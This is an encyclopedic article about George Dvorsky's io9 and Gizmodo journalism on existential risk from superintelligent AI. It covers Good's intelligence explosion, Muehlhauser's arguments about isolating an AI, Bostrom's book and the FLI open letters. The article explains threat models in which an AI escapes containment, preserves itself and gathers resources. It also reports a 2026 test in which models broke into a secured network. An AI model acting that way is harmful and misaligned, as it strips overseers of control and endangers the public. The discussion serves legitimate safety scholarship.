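# George Dvorsky's io9 and Gizmodo articles on the risk from superintelligent AI

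## Who George Dvorsky is and the ideas he reported

George Dvorsky is a Canadian science journalist and futurist who has written for the websites io9 and Gizmodo since 2012. He is also a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to overcome the present limits of human bodies and minds. He reports mostly on space, archaeology and other sciences, but from the early 2010s he also wrote a series of articles on the possibility that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could cause human extinction. ASI means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. When he began, the arguments about this risk were known mostly to a few philosophers, AI theorists and readers of specialist blogs. He brought them to a much larger audience, and by 2021 he had moved from explaining them to calling for a worldwide ban on ASI.

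### From a blog to Gizmodo

Dvorsky made his name as a blogger. His blog, Sentient Developments (2006), had a podcast by January of that year, covering subjects such as transhumanism, disaster prevention and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He was also a founding member of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes set up in 2004 to promote the view that technology can increase freedom and well-being in democratic societies. Dvorsky came to chair its board and ran its programme on legal rights for highly intelligent animals. He therefore had a connection to Bostrom well before he became a journalist and reported Bostrom's ideas about superintelligence.

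Dvorsky moved to io9 in the spring of 2012. In March he had proposed on his blog taking the planet Mercury apart to build a shell of solar collectors around the sun, and a Forbes blogger and the astronomer Phil Plait attacked the plan's energy budget. He was a guest blogger at io9 from 30 April to 3 May, as IEET announced in *George Dvorsky guest blogging on io9* (2012), and joined full time on 4 June. IEET called him a contributing editor in *George Dvorsky is now a Contributing Editor at io9* (2012), while io9 welcomed him as a staff writer and listed artificial intelligence among his specialties. He kept his blog, and IEET went on republishing his work. He also kept his seat on IEET's board, so he reported on these ideas while holding office in an organisation that promoted some of them. io9 disclosed this in its welcome note.

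Annalee Newitz and Charlie Jane Anders founded io9 in January 2008 for Gawker Media, a company that ran about a dozen blogs. Newitz recalls on the website Techsploitation that the model was *OMNI*, a 1970s magazine that mixed science journalism with science fiction, and that io9 grew to more than 10 million readers a month. The founding idea left plenty of room for superintelligence. "Often, the weirdest notions about the future turn out to be right," Newitz writes. When IEET described io9 as a popular science website, Amor Mundi's *Science? Or Science Fiction?* (2012) replied that it was really a site for science fiction and its fans, though a good one, and called IEET a "Stealth Robot Cult outfit". The remark about IEET is just an insult, but the point about io9 is fairer, because an article on machines that might wipe out humanity reads differently beside reviews of films with that plot.

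In January 2015 Gawker put Newitz in charge of both io9's staff of eleven and Gizmodo's staff of twenty-two, partly because roughly 12% of what the two sites published overlapped. That December Gawker merged io9 into Gizmodo, its technology site (Newitz dates the merger to 2016). The old articles moved too, which is why a piece Dvorsky wrote for io9 in 2013 now has a gizmodo.com address. Gawker went bankrupt in 2016, and Gizmodo has since had several owners, most recently Keleops Media. Gizmodo still uses the name io9 for its section on science fiction and fantasy.

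Dvorsky stayed on at Gizmodo. The Space Show's *George Dvorsky*, a profile from a radio programme on space, lists him as a senior staff reporter there, covering the space industry, astronomy, archaeology and anthropology. Gizmodo's *George Dvorsky*, his current staff page, is headed "Senior Editor, Science", though its text calls him "deputy editor". Neither profile lists AI among his subjects, and his articles on superintelligence are a small part of what he has published.

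### The terms and Good's argument

In a June 2009 post on Sentient Developments, Dvorsky ranked intelligence as the most powerful force in the universe, ahead of self-replication, gamma-ray bursts and giant black holes. He defined a superintelligent agent as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including problem solving, scientific creativity and social skills, and said it may or may not be conscious. The wording closely follows Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. Dvorsky added that such an agent might carry out any goal people gave it, within the limits of physics and its resources.

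Superintelligence is distinct from two less capable kinds of AI. Narrow AI, which Dvorsky also calls weak AI, is strong in one defined area and incapable outside it, like a chess program that cannot play draughts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do any intellectual task that a human can. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) use "AI existential safety" to mean the effort to keep AI from posing risks at least as grave as extinction. The control problem, which is how people could control an AI much smarter than they are, is central to that effort.

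The argument for expecting a jump from AGI to something far beyond it goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In an argument published in 1965, Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and each of those could do the same. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" Good wrote (quoted in Mind Matters, 2019), and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

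That proviso is an early form of the control problem, but Good did little to develop it. According to a Gizmodo article, he considered the whole development inevitable and beneficial, and expected machines to meet every human need afterwards. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. That prediction was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

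Good's argument is weakest on speed. His steps establish that a loop exists, but a loop can run slowly if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Vinding presses this objection in *When Machines Improve Machines* with an example from the writer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that help design the next chips. Some of the calculations are ones no human could do. Machines have therefore helped improve machines for decades, and the result has been steady growth without an explosion. A defender of Good can answer that people still did an essential share of the work at Intel and so held down the pace, whereas Good's machine needs no people. The remaining question is whether removing the human share would speed up the loop faster than the problems get harder, and that can't be answered from Good's definition or Intel's history.

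The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* cites a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers in which 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least as likely as not. The survey defined this as AI taking over most research and development and making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The survey measures only opinion, and the institute citing it campaigns on the issue, but the result shows that the idea had moved a long way from the fringe where Dvorsky found it. The danger may not depend on an explosion. The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, whose case Mind Matters was discussing, argued that companies have every incentive to keep improving AI past the human level anyway, and that a sufficiently advanced system would by default try to preserve itself and acquire resources.

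### What he wrote before io9

In 2021 Dvorsky said that he had been writing about artificial superintelligence for the better part of 20 years. His blog supports at least fourteen of those years. On 5 August 2007 he published an article there on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy so old and large shows no sign of other civilisations. Centauri Dreams' *Musings on a Living Cosmos* (2007) recommended the series two days later, which confirms the date. Superintelligence is a small part of the article. Dvorsky considered self-replicating probes that could sterilise every planet they reached, and offered "a malign artificial superintelligence" as one possible reason for a civilisation to release them. He added that nobody had come to help humanity, so it would have to survive the Singularity "or any other existential risks for that matter" on its own. He was writing columns elsewhere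 by 2003, so he may have written about superintelligence earlier.

In those years Dvorsky discussed the subject using the word "Singularity", which he defined unusually strictly. In *The Singularity is not what you think*, posted on 13 May 2008, he argued that the word named a blind spot, not an event, a process or any particular outcome. Technology was changing ever faster, he wrote, and machines might come to redesign themselves until they were thousands of times more powerful than a human mind. He argued that nobody could extrapolate beyond that point. He regarded predictions of a sudden takeoff of superintelligence as hypotheses meant to replace the word with something more definite. He expected people nearer the time to see more clearly and to stop using the term.

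Three weeks later, Dvorsky was much less detached. The comics writer Warren Ellis had called the Singularity a religious faith for technologists, one that "throws off no evidence of its ever intending to exist". Dvorsky replied on 3 June 2008 that denying the Singularity would one day look as irresponsible as denying man-made climate change, and that inaction had consequences in both cases. He said that to make the debate respectable, supporters should promote sympathetic thinkers such as Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the Singularity. They should also find well-known people willing to stake their reputations on the issue, present the scenarios as scientific hypotheses, and show critics "no quarter".

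This reply is less convincing than it sounds. Dvorsky listed theorists and asked whether Ellis had refuted them, but he had no equivalent of the measurements climate scientists could cite, so he didn't answer the complaint about evidence. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his post from three weeks earlier, since it is odd to accuse anyone of denying a blind spot in human foresight. As a plan for publicity, though, it describes fairly well what he later did at io9, where he presented the arguments of respected thinkers to a general audience.

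In his posts on Sentient Developments, Dvorsky regularly mentioned catastrophe but never dwelt on it. In February 2008 he called the future of the *Terminator* films one of the more disturbing he knew, and thought that robot armies and machines smarter than people gave reason "to pause for thought". In March 2009 he wrote that a Singularity could bring an era of wisdom and prosperity or the end of the human species. He did not say which he thought more likely, and the posts contain no proposal for controlling such a machine and no call to slow down. In December 2007 he argued that speculation about future machine minds should be limited to those that leave a civilisation alive, since the others eliminate themselves. That argument belongs to his work on the Fermi paradox, which concerns what kinds of civilisation last, and it does not help anyone trying to build a safe machine.

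His fullest statement came on 23 August 2010, in the Sentient Developments post *It's not all about Ray*. Mocking Kurzweil had become fashionable, and Dvorsky feared that people were dismissing the whole subject along with him. He thought this could be dangerous because the field "may prove crucial to the creation of a survivable future". He also thought Kurzweil defined the Singularity poorly by equating it with the accelerating growth of all technology, while others in the field meant Good's intelligence explosion. The post then introduced nine other thinkers, including Good, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom had argued in 1998 that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century. Dvorsky described Yudkowsky as concerned mainly with the Singularity as a possible extinction event.

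He was cautious about dates himself. That same month Futurismic, a science fiction site, quoted his guess that emulating a human brain on a computer would take 50 to 75 years, along with his cheerful admission that he had no real basis for the figure. He thought Kurzweil's date of 2030 was too soon. Dvorsky believed at the time that reverse engineering the brain was the right way to build AI. The field instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of data, so his estimate is little help in predicting when superintelligence might come.

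### The institutes behind the ideas

Most of the people and arguments in his later articles came from three organisations. Yudkowsky co-founded the oldest in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Goertzel (2015) uses both names in a review for IEET's journal; he was once a research director there and later criticised its views. MIRI worked on what it called Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. It also ran the Singularity Summits, which Dvorsky advertised on his blog. The speakers in 2010 included Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year. MIRI has since given up most of its technical research because it concluded that the work would not succeed in time, and it now campaigns for governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its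 chief executive, Malo Bourgon, has discussed an international agreement on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes its task as "anticipating and preventing threats to human civilization", and its researchers studied AI as one of several such threats. On its website, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) described Dvorsky's August 2010 list as a reference to an expert in "Singularity Studies", presumably Bostrom. For several years before Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring or raising money.

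The youngest of the three, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), dates from 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Krakovna and two others founded it to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In its first years, it funded AI safety research with $10 million from Elon Musk. It is still active in 2026, mostly as a campaigner, and is best known for its open letters, including the 2015 letter that Dvorsky signed.

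## Explaining the danger to io9 readers, 2013 and 2014

By the spring of 2013 Dvorsky was warning io9's readers about a danger he expected to arrive before superintelligence. In *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* he argued that narrow AI could cause a disaster by itself, and that the disaster would unfold very fast but people could probably still contain it. Gizmodo's copy of the article has lost its byline and date, but Daveski17 (2013), a member of the Wilders Security forum, quoted its opening on 1 April 2013, so it had appeared by then. The evidence that Dvorsky wrote it is circumstantial but strong. He covered AI for io9, and he linked to the article from a later interview that he signed.

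### A disaster before superintelligence

Dvorsky thought that a general AI able to improve itself would end human control for good, while a disaster caused by narrow AI would be "containable. But just barely." He worried more about the speed of narrow systems than their power, since the damage might be done before anyone understood what was happening. People were handing more and more decisions to these systems, which have no common sense, while power grids, factories and markets were becoming more closely connected. He imagined a failed grid, a damaged nuclear plant, a global economic collapse or a seized military installation. He also described a narrow AI that carries out a badly worded goal, giving far too much weight to one part of it.

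He gave little reason to think that people could contain any of this, except that a narrow system does not make itself smarter. But a program that copies itself can be very hard to remove even if it never gets smarter, and his list of dangers included such a program, a "propagating blight." He also called this period possibly the most dangerous in human history, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the later danger is the one nobody could contain.

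None of Dvorsky's four main examples combines AI with lasting harm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a worm meant to measure the size of the internet. It exploited known weaknesses in Unix software, copied itself onto thousands of computers and disrupted connections for days. The worm supports Dvorsky's lesson that accidents happen despite good intentions, but it contained no AI, so it is evidence about networks and careless programming. He also called it the first worm in history, but researchers at Xerox had experimented with worms years earlier.

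His best example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which he misdated to 5 May. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a few minutes, and roughly $1 trillion in market value disappeared before prices began to recover. US regulators found that trading firms' programs, which could make hundreds of transactions a second, had made the fall worse by selling aggressively and then withdrawing from the market. This supports Dvorsky's point about speed, because no human trader could have followed events as they happened. He admitted that it was unclear how much the programs were to blame, but he left out two relevant details. The regulators traced the start of the fall partly to a fund's automated selling program that followed trading volume and ignored price, which is close to his worry about badly worded goals. The fall stopped after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds,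 so in this case an automated system did contain the problem.

Dvorsky also used the example of Watson, the IBM AI system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Under the category "U.S. Cities", Watson had to name a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle of that war. It answered Toronto. David Ferrucci, who led the project, said that he did not know why Watson got particular questions right or wrong, and Dvorsky concluded that nobody could predict the mistakes of such systems. This is a fair point about opacity, but the example does not show that AI "fails big time". Watson's confidence in the answer was low, so it staked only $947 and went on to win the match. Dvorsky's partial defence of the guess is also mistaken, because Billy Bishop, the namesake of one of Toronto's airports, was a First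 World War pilot.

Stuxnet, the last example, was a computer virus that the United States used against the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It shows that code can damage physical machinery, but it is weak evidence about accidents or AI because people designed it to attack one target. Dvorsky called it "a pale shadow of things to come". He expected later programs to work out for themselves how an enemy's systems operated and then take them over, and he thought this could start an arms race.

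### The forecast and the test of December 2026

Dvorsky thought the first true AI catastrophe was several decades away, because infrastructure was not yet connected enough for anything really terrible to happen. He expected power systems to be vulnerable to both errors and attacks by the 2040s, "if not sooner".

The attacking software has arrived much earlier than that. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had tried to secure the network and had left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded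 in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as that April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through an easier network, in 3 out of 10 attempts.

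This was a test on an office network, not a power grid, and no real company lost anything. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not fulfil Dvorsky's forecast of a catastrophe. It does show that software that can find its own way into a well-defended system, one of the conditions he thought necessary, exists well over a decade before the 2040s. The institute said its results support rating both models "Critical" on OpenAI's scale, a rating given to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

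Dvorsky was further off about the kind of machine involved. He expected the first disaster to come from a powerful and stupid system, but the models that broke into the network are general-purpose and also write prose and prove theorems. A future disaster could still begin with a stupid mistake, but his sharp division between narrow AI and everything after it no longer fits the systems in use.

### The interview with Luke Muehlhauser

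Dvorsky turned to superintelligence itself in io9's *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won’t kill us?*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. Dvorsky asked about Spike Jonze's film *Her* as a new release, which puts the interview around the start of 2014. Muehlhauser had been a network administrator in Los Angeles. In 2010 he read Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine and assumed that such an important problem must have hundreds of millions of dollars in funding, but then found that fewer than five people in the world worked on it full-time. He became an intern at MIRI in April 2011 and its chief executive that November.

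Dvorsky liked the film *Her* but thought its premise absurd, because the economy hardly changes after machines smarter than people arrive. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who compared the film to a version of *Titanic* in which the hole in the ship only lets in pleasant fresh air.

Muehlhauser worried most about lack of time. He thought people might learn to control a self-improving AI if they had fifty years of trial and error, but that machines might gain control of the planet too quickly for that. One reason was what he and Bostrom called a computing overhang. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence remains unsolved, there will be so much cheap hardware when somebody solves it that the new AIs can run in enormous numbers of copies and could soon outnumber people. This argument assumes that software is the last obstacle. Developers have reached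 today's models largely by spending more and more on computing power, so there was no great stock of idle machines for them to use. Part of the argument still holds, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training a model can run a great many copies at once.

His other reason was self-improvement. He extended Good's argument by explaining why an AI would try to improve itself. A more capable AI is better able to reach its goal, whatever that is, so researching how to improve itself is a useful step towards almost any goal, and he joked that this is why self-improvement books sell so well.

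Dvorsky discussed possible exceptions in another io9 article, *How Artificial Superintelligence Will Give Birth To Itself*, which Gizmodo Australia republished. James Miller, who wrote *Singularity Rising*, gave him four reasons why an AI might not modify itself. Its code might make it unwilling to. It might already need so much hardware that it could not get more for a while, which is the opposite of a computing overhang. It might be a copy of a human brain that nobody, including the copy, understood well enough to alter. Or it might avoid changing its ultimate goals, since a version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Only this last reason is likely to be permanent, and it does not stop an AI from improving everything except its goals. Miller still expected a human-level AI to become superintelligent soon afterwards. It could make many slightly altered copies of itself,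 keep whichever worked best, and repeat the process.

Muehlhauser argued that capability and goals are roughly "orthogonal", meaning that they can vary independently. He was replying to the hope that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also be too wise to harm it. Someone could build a very intelligent system to raise Shell's share price or to filter spam, and more intelligence would only make it better at that task. He acknowledged exceptions and caveats. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees kindness. But it shows only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible, not how likely people are to build one, which depends on how they train it.

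Dvorsky then asked why people could not simply keep a dangerous AI off the internet. Muehlhauser thought isolation worth studying but not enough. A careful project might isolate its AI, he said, but its rivals would be tempted not to, because an AI can do more for its owner when it has access to the world, for instance by playing the stock market. Isolation also requires people to keep outwitting something more ingenious than they are, and he did not expect them to succeed forever. He has been largely right about the incentives, since companies now sell AI agents for their ability to use the internet and other software. The Zero Energy test gives some support to his doubts about human ingenuity, because the models found routes that the network's builders had not deliberately put there, although they were attacking a network rather than escaping from one.

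If people cannot confine a superintelligence, its goals have to be good. Dvorsky asked whether it would be risky to give machines humanity's present values, given its poor record. Muehlhauser agreed that it would, and shuddered to think what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and fixed in it even their most progressive morals. He preferred indirect normativity, in which programmers give the AI a process for learning what values it ought to have, rather than a finished list. The AI would complete the process before it started to reshape the world. This could let it correct its makers' moral mistakes, but people would still have to choose the process, and a mistake in that choice could be just as lasting as a mistake in a list. Muehlhauser said the proposals were abstract and at an early stage. MIRI was also studying how a system could keep good goals while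 rewriting its own code, but only in simplified mathematical models that he described as very far from how a real AI would work.

He thought a safe superintelligence could bring benefits on the scale of flourishing civilisations throughout our galactic supercluster, but he was "pretty pessimistic" about getting one. He considered control a much harder problem than global warming or the risks of synthetic biology, and did not think civilisation was becoming competent fast enough to solve it in time. As far as he knew, only MIRI and FHI were paying anyone to work on it full-time. His prediction was also an appeal for more researchers, from which his own institute stood to gain.

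Dvorsky did not press Muehlhauser on any of this. He opened by telling readers that an AI vastly more powerful than people "will emerge" and that humans would then no longer be in charge. He never asked whether such a machine was possible, when it might arrive or what Muehlhauser's critics thought. He raised common objections, but in a form that let Muehlhauser dismiss them. Neither man considered not building the machine. Dvorsky wrote that the trick would be to program every superintelligence to be friendly, which left only the question of how to do it. The interview is a clear and unusually complete introduction to MIRI's thinking, but readers could not tell from it which parts other experts disputed.

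### Asimov's laws

Many readers already knew Isaac Asimov's proposal for making machines safe, the three laws he gave his fictional robots in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. In *Why Asimov’s Three Laws Of Robotics Can’t Protect Us* (2014), Dvorsky asked whether the laws would work outside fiction. The question was reasonable, because Asimov himself had written in 1981 that the laws were the only way for rational people to deal with robots. Dvorsky wrote that the laws were 50 years old, but they were over 70.

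Dvorsky consulted Ben Goertzel, formerly of MIRI, and Louie Helm, its deputy director. Both rejected Asimov's laws, as the full text at Gizmodo Australia shows. Goertzel said the laws' terms are ambiguous, so their effect depends on the mind interpreting them. Asimov had also meant them to fail in interesting ways, because those failures gave him his plots. Goertzel thought rules could still help a machine that already had a flexible moral sense, much as they help people, but could not be the core of its ethics.

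Helm's case was harsher and weaker. He objected that the laws set robots and people against each other, that researchers had rejected them and that they fail even in the stories. He also called deontology, the family of ethical theories based on duties and rules, a "broken foundation", and compared most of its remaining defenders to supporters of intelligent design. That comparison is wrong, because slightly more professional philosophers favoured deontology than consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, in the 2009 PhilPapers survey. Dvorsky printed the remark without comment. The laws fail for Goertzel's reasons whether or not deontology is true.

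Dvorsky also asked whether keeping intelligent robots subservient was a kind of prejudice. Goertzel agreed that humans had more rights than robots in Asimov's societies and that the laws were there to enforce this. Helm answered that developers should not build conscious machines, and he did not believe anyone could do so by accident. The blogger at Rad Geek People's Daily, who was replying to the article, considered this moral question the central one and thought it "actually evil" to program an intelligent robot with such laws, however well they worked.

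Dvorsky reported that Goertzel and Helm were "on the same page" about how to build safe AI. They agreed that much remained to be learned but disagreed about how to learn it. Goertzel wanted to build early general systems and experiment on them, because he thought good theories would probably come only afterwards. He said the people who invented language had not waited for a theory of it. Helm wanted researchers to turn the philosophical questions into precise mathematics before engineers relied on the answers. Dvorsky's report glossed over this difference, which was perhaps the most important practical disagreement in the field. The AI companies have since done roughly what Goertzel recommended. They have learned a great deal from experiments, but they still have no theory that would let them guarantee a system's behaviour.

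### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Muehlhauser had told io9's readers to expect a book from Bostrom with a good chapter on isolating an AI. That book, *Superintelligence*, is the fullest statement of these arguments. It came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*).

*Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's review for the journal *Futures*, explains Bostrom's argument clearly. Bostrom thought that human-level AI had a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and that machines could then go far beyond people because their makers can copy, edit and enlarge them. He treated the speed of that growth as the effort put into improving a system's intelligence divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows along with its intelligence.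 Growth is then exponential if the difficulty stays constant, but only steady if the difficulty rises as fast as the effort. With fast growth, one project might get so far ahead that it could impose its goals on the whole world. Those goals could be almost anything, because a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Whatever they were, the AI would probably find it useful to protect itself and gather resources. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was the likely outcome unless people learned beforehand how to give such a system safe goals, and he argued that most of the obvious methods would fail.

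The critics whom Brundage cites mostly disputed the speed of the predicted intelligence explosion. Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project could not outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who went through the book in detail, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology makes it advance faster, which weakens the link between effort and progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has since become a prominent voice warning of the danger, suggested that complexity might limit how far intelligence can grow, noting that whales and elephants have larger brains than people but are not superintelligent. These are serious doubts about a sudden explosion, but they count for less against the claim that a machine's intelligence does not make its goals good.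 Even if AI improved more slowly, people would still need some way to control it.

io9 seems to have published no review or excerpt of *Superintelligence* and no interview with Bostrom about it. Other outlets gave the book more room. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a discussion thread on MetaFilter, links to an excerpt at Slate and a review at Reason. When io9 did run a long excerpt from a book on the subject, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the book was *Our Final Invention* by the documentary maker James Barrat. Barrat was also one of Dvorsky's main sources for the article on how a superintelligence might create itself. Its list of sources includes an earlier collection that Bostrom co-edited, but not *Superintelligence*. Dvorsky's readers therefore met the book mainly as an authority mentioned in other articles, and got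 most of its ideas from Muehlhauser.

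## The 2015 open letter, the UN meeting and the 2016 article on AI myths

FLI wrote an open letter about the direction of AI research, and Galef (2015) announced it on the institute's website on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Within days Dvorsky, who had already been reporting on the cause, had signed the letter and covered it for io9.

### The January letter

The letter is short and mild. Its signatories observed that AI research was making steady progress, that even small improvements were now worth large sums, and that the benefits might include an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached document suggested topics in fields ranging from economics and law to computer security. When AI Magazine printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities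 for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed. The first signatories included Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who both thought the fear of superintelligence was overblown.

In *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, io9 said that the signatories "are not calling for a ban on AI research and development" and wanted "responsible oversight" instead. They were not calling for a ban, but the reporter added the part about oversight. The letter recommends research and doesn't mention oversight by governments or anyone else, so a scientist could sign it while opposing any supervision of that research. "Letter of Warning" is also a strong description of a text whose most negative phrase is "potential pitfalls".

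The surviving copy of the article has no byline, but its writer noted that hundreds of people had signed, "myself included". Dvorsky is among the first hundred names on AI Magazine's list of the earliest signatories, where he is described as contributing editor of io9 and chair of IEET's board.

Many news organisations forbid their reporters to sign petitions on subjects they cover, because a reporter who wants a document to succeed is badly placed to notice its faults. The io9 article shows some of this problem. It quotes no critic, and it ends by recruiting readers to sign, telling them where to add their names. Dvorsky also signed with his job title, so he lent the letter io9's name as well as his own. In his defence, he told readers in the article that he had signed. His opinions had been public for years, and keeping his name off the list would not have made him neutral. The letter also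 asked for little that anyone opposed.

On balance, the January article did little harm. The later coverage is harder to defend because it omitted the disclosure. When Dvorsky reported on FLI's next letter in July, he mentioned the January letter but not that he had signed it, and io9's readers could not be expected to remember that.

Other journalists had treated the letter much more dramatically. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of turning a "pretty bloodless" document into a call to save humanity from machines. Its writer complained that such reporters interviewed nobody, padded their stories with old remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and added a frightening headline. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said it was partly meant to calm the public.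 He said superintelligence was one thing people could worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna of FLI was alarmed that coverage had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

About half of this complaint applies to the io9 article. It opens with Hawking and Musk, contains no interviews and consists largely of text from FLI's website. But apart from the word "oversight", it does not misreport the letter's aim. It quotes the hopeful passage about disease and poverty at length and never mentions superintelligence or extinction, so it is calmer than most of Dvorsky's earlier writing on the subject.

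Popular Science had to correct its complaint almost at once. After Musk announced his gift to FLI for safety research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, the magazine added an update conceding that its piece had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence. The reporters had misread the letter, but they were partly right about some of the people behind it.

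### Autonomous weapons and the United Nations

FLI's second letter of 2015 did ask for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) records that the letter was released on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, with more than 3,000 signatures from researchers and related professionals. Dvorsky covered this letter too, since *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban On AI Weapons* gives his Twitter address as the author's contact. He did not say whether he had signed it.

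The signatories wanted to prohibit "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They argued that if one major military power pressed ahead with these weapons, the others would follow, and that the weapons would be much harder to contain than nuclear ones. Unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare or expensive materials, so the signatories expected that every significant army could mass-produce them and that they would eventually reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The letter called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Its signatories accepted that AI could make battlefields safer, and objected only to this use of it.

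Dvorsky called the prospect of militarised AI frightening and quoted the argument in full, but he included no one who doubted that a ban could work. The picture at the top came from the film *Terminator Genisys*. Popular Science's complaint about carnival coverage fits this article better than the January one, although this letter really was a warning.

io9 covered superintelligence again in October, in an article about a United Nations meeting held on the 14th. The copy on Gizmodo Australia also has no byline. Georgia's UN representatives and the UN's crime and justice research institute organised the meeting to discuss the security risks of new technologies, including chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Tegmark and Bostrom spoke about AI. The article includes little of what Tegmark said and relies instead on a warning he had published the year before with Hawking and two other scientists.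 They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether it can be controlled at all.

Bostrom warned the delegates, as he had in his book, that the control problem was still unsolved. He also argued that all the really big existential risks come from human activity, since humanity has already survived plagues, earthquakes and asteroid strikes. He recommended a field of research on control that would attract top mathematicians and computer scientists, close cooperation between safety researchers and AI developers, and a commitment from everyone involved to develop superintelligence for the common good. The article doesn't report that he asked the delegates for a treaty or a law.

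The article also does not report any delegate's response, so readers could not tell whether the talks had persuaded anyone. The writer thought superintelligence might be decades away but that it was never too early to start, and ended with "Kudos to all those involved." If Dvorsky wrote this, as seems likely, he congratulated a co-founder of FLI and a member of its scientific advisory board nine months after signing their letter, and did not mention the connection.

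### Ten myths about AI

Dvorsky published *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong* at Gizmodo in March 2016, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. He listed ten common beliefs about AI as myths and answered each with what he called the reality. Some of the answers are sound and brief. Following the roboticist Murray Shanahan, he wrote that intelligence does not require consciousness. He also wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would have better means than androids with machine guns. He blamed an "uncritical media" and the *Terminator* films for confusion on this point, though his own article eight months earlier had carried the *Terminator* picture.

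The hardest passage concerns the belief that a superintelligence would be too smart to make mistakes. It begins with Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who thought most stories of AI catastrophe were incoherent. In those stories, he said, the machine knows that destroying humanity results from a flaw in its design and does it anyway. He argued that a machine that could accept such a contradiction would have been doing so for as long as it had existed. The errors would have spread through everything it knew, leaving it too stupid to threaten anybody.

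Peter McIntyre and Stuart Armstrong of FHI disagreed. They thought an AI would follow its program, and that a clever enough one would also recognize how this differed from what its makers had wanted. McIntyre said a superintelligence "will know exactly what we meant for it to do". He compared it to a householder who understands that a mouse wants food and shelter but still wants it out of the house. An AI could likewise "know what we want, and still be indifferent to that".

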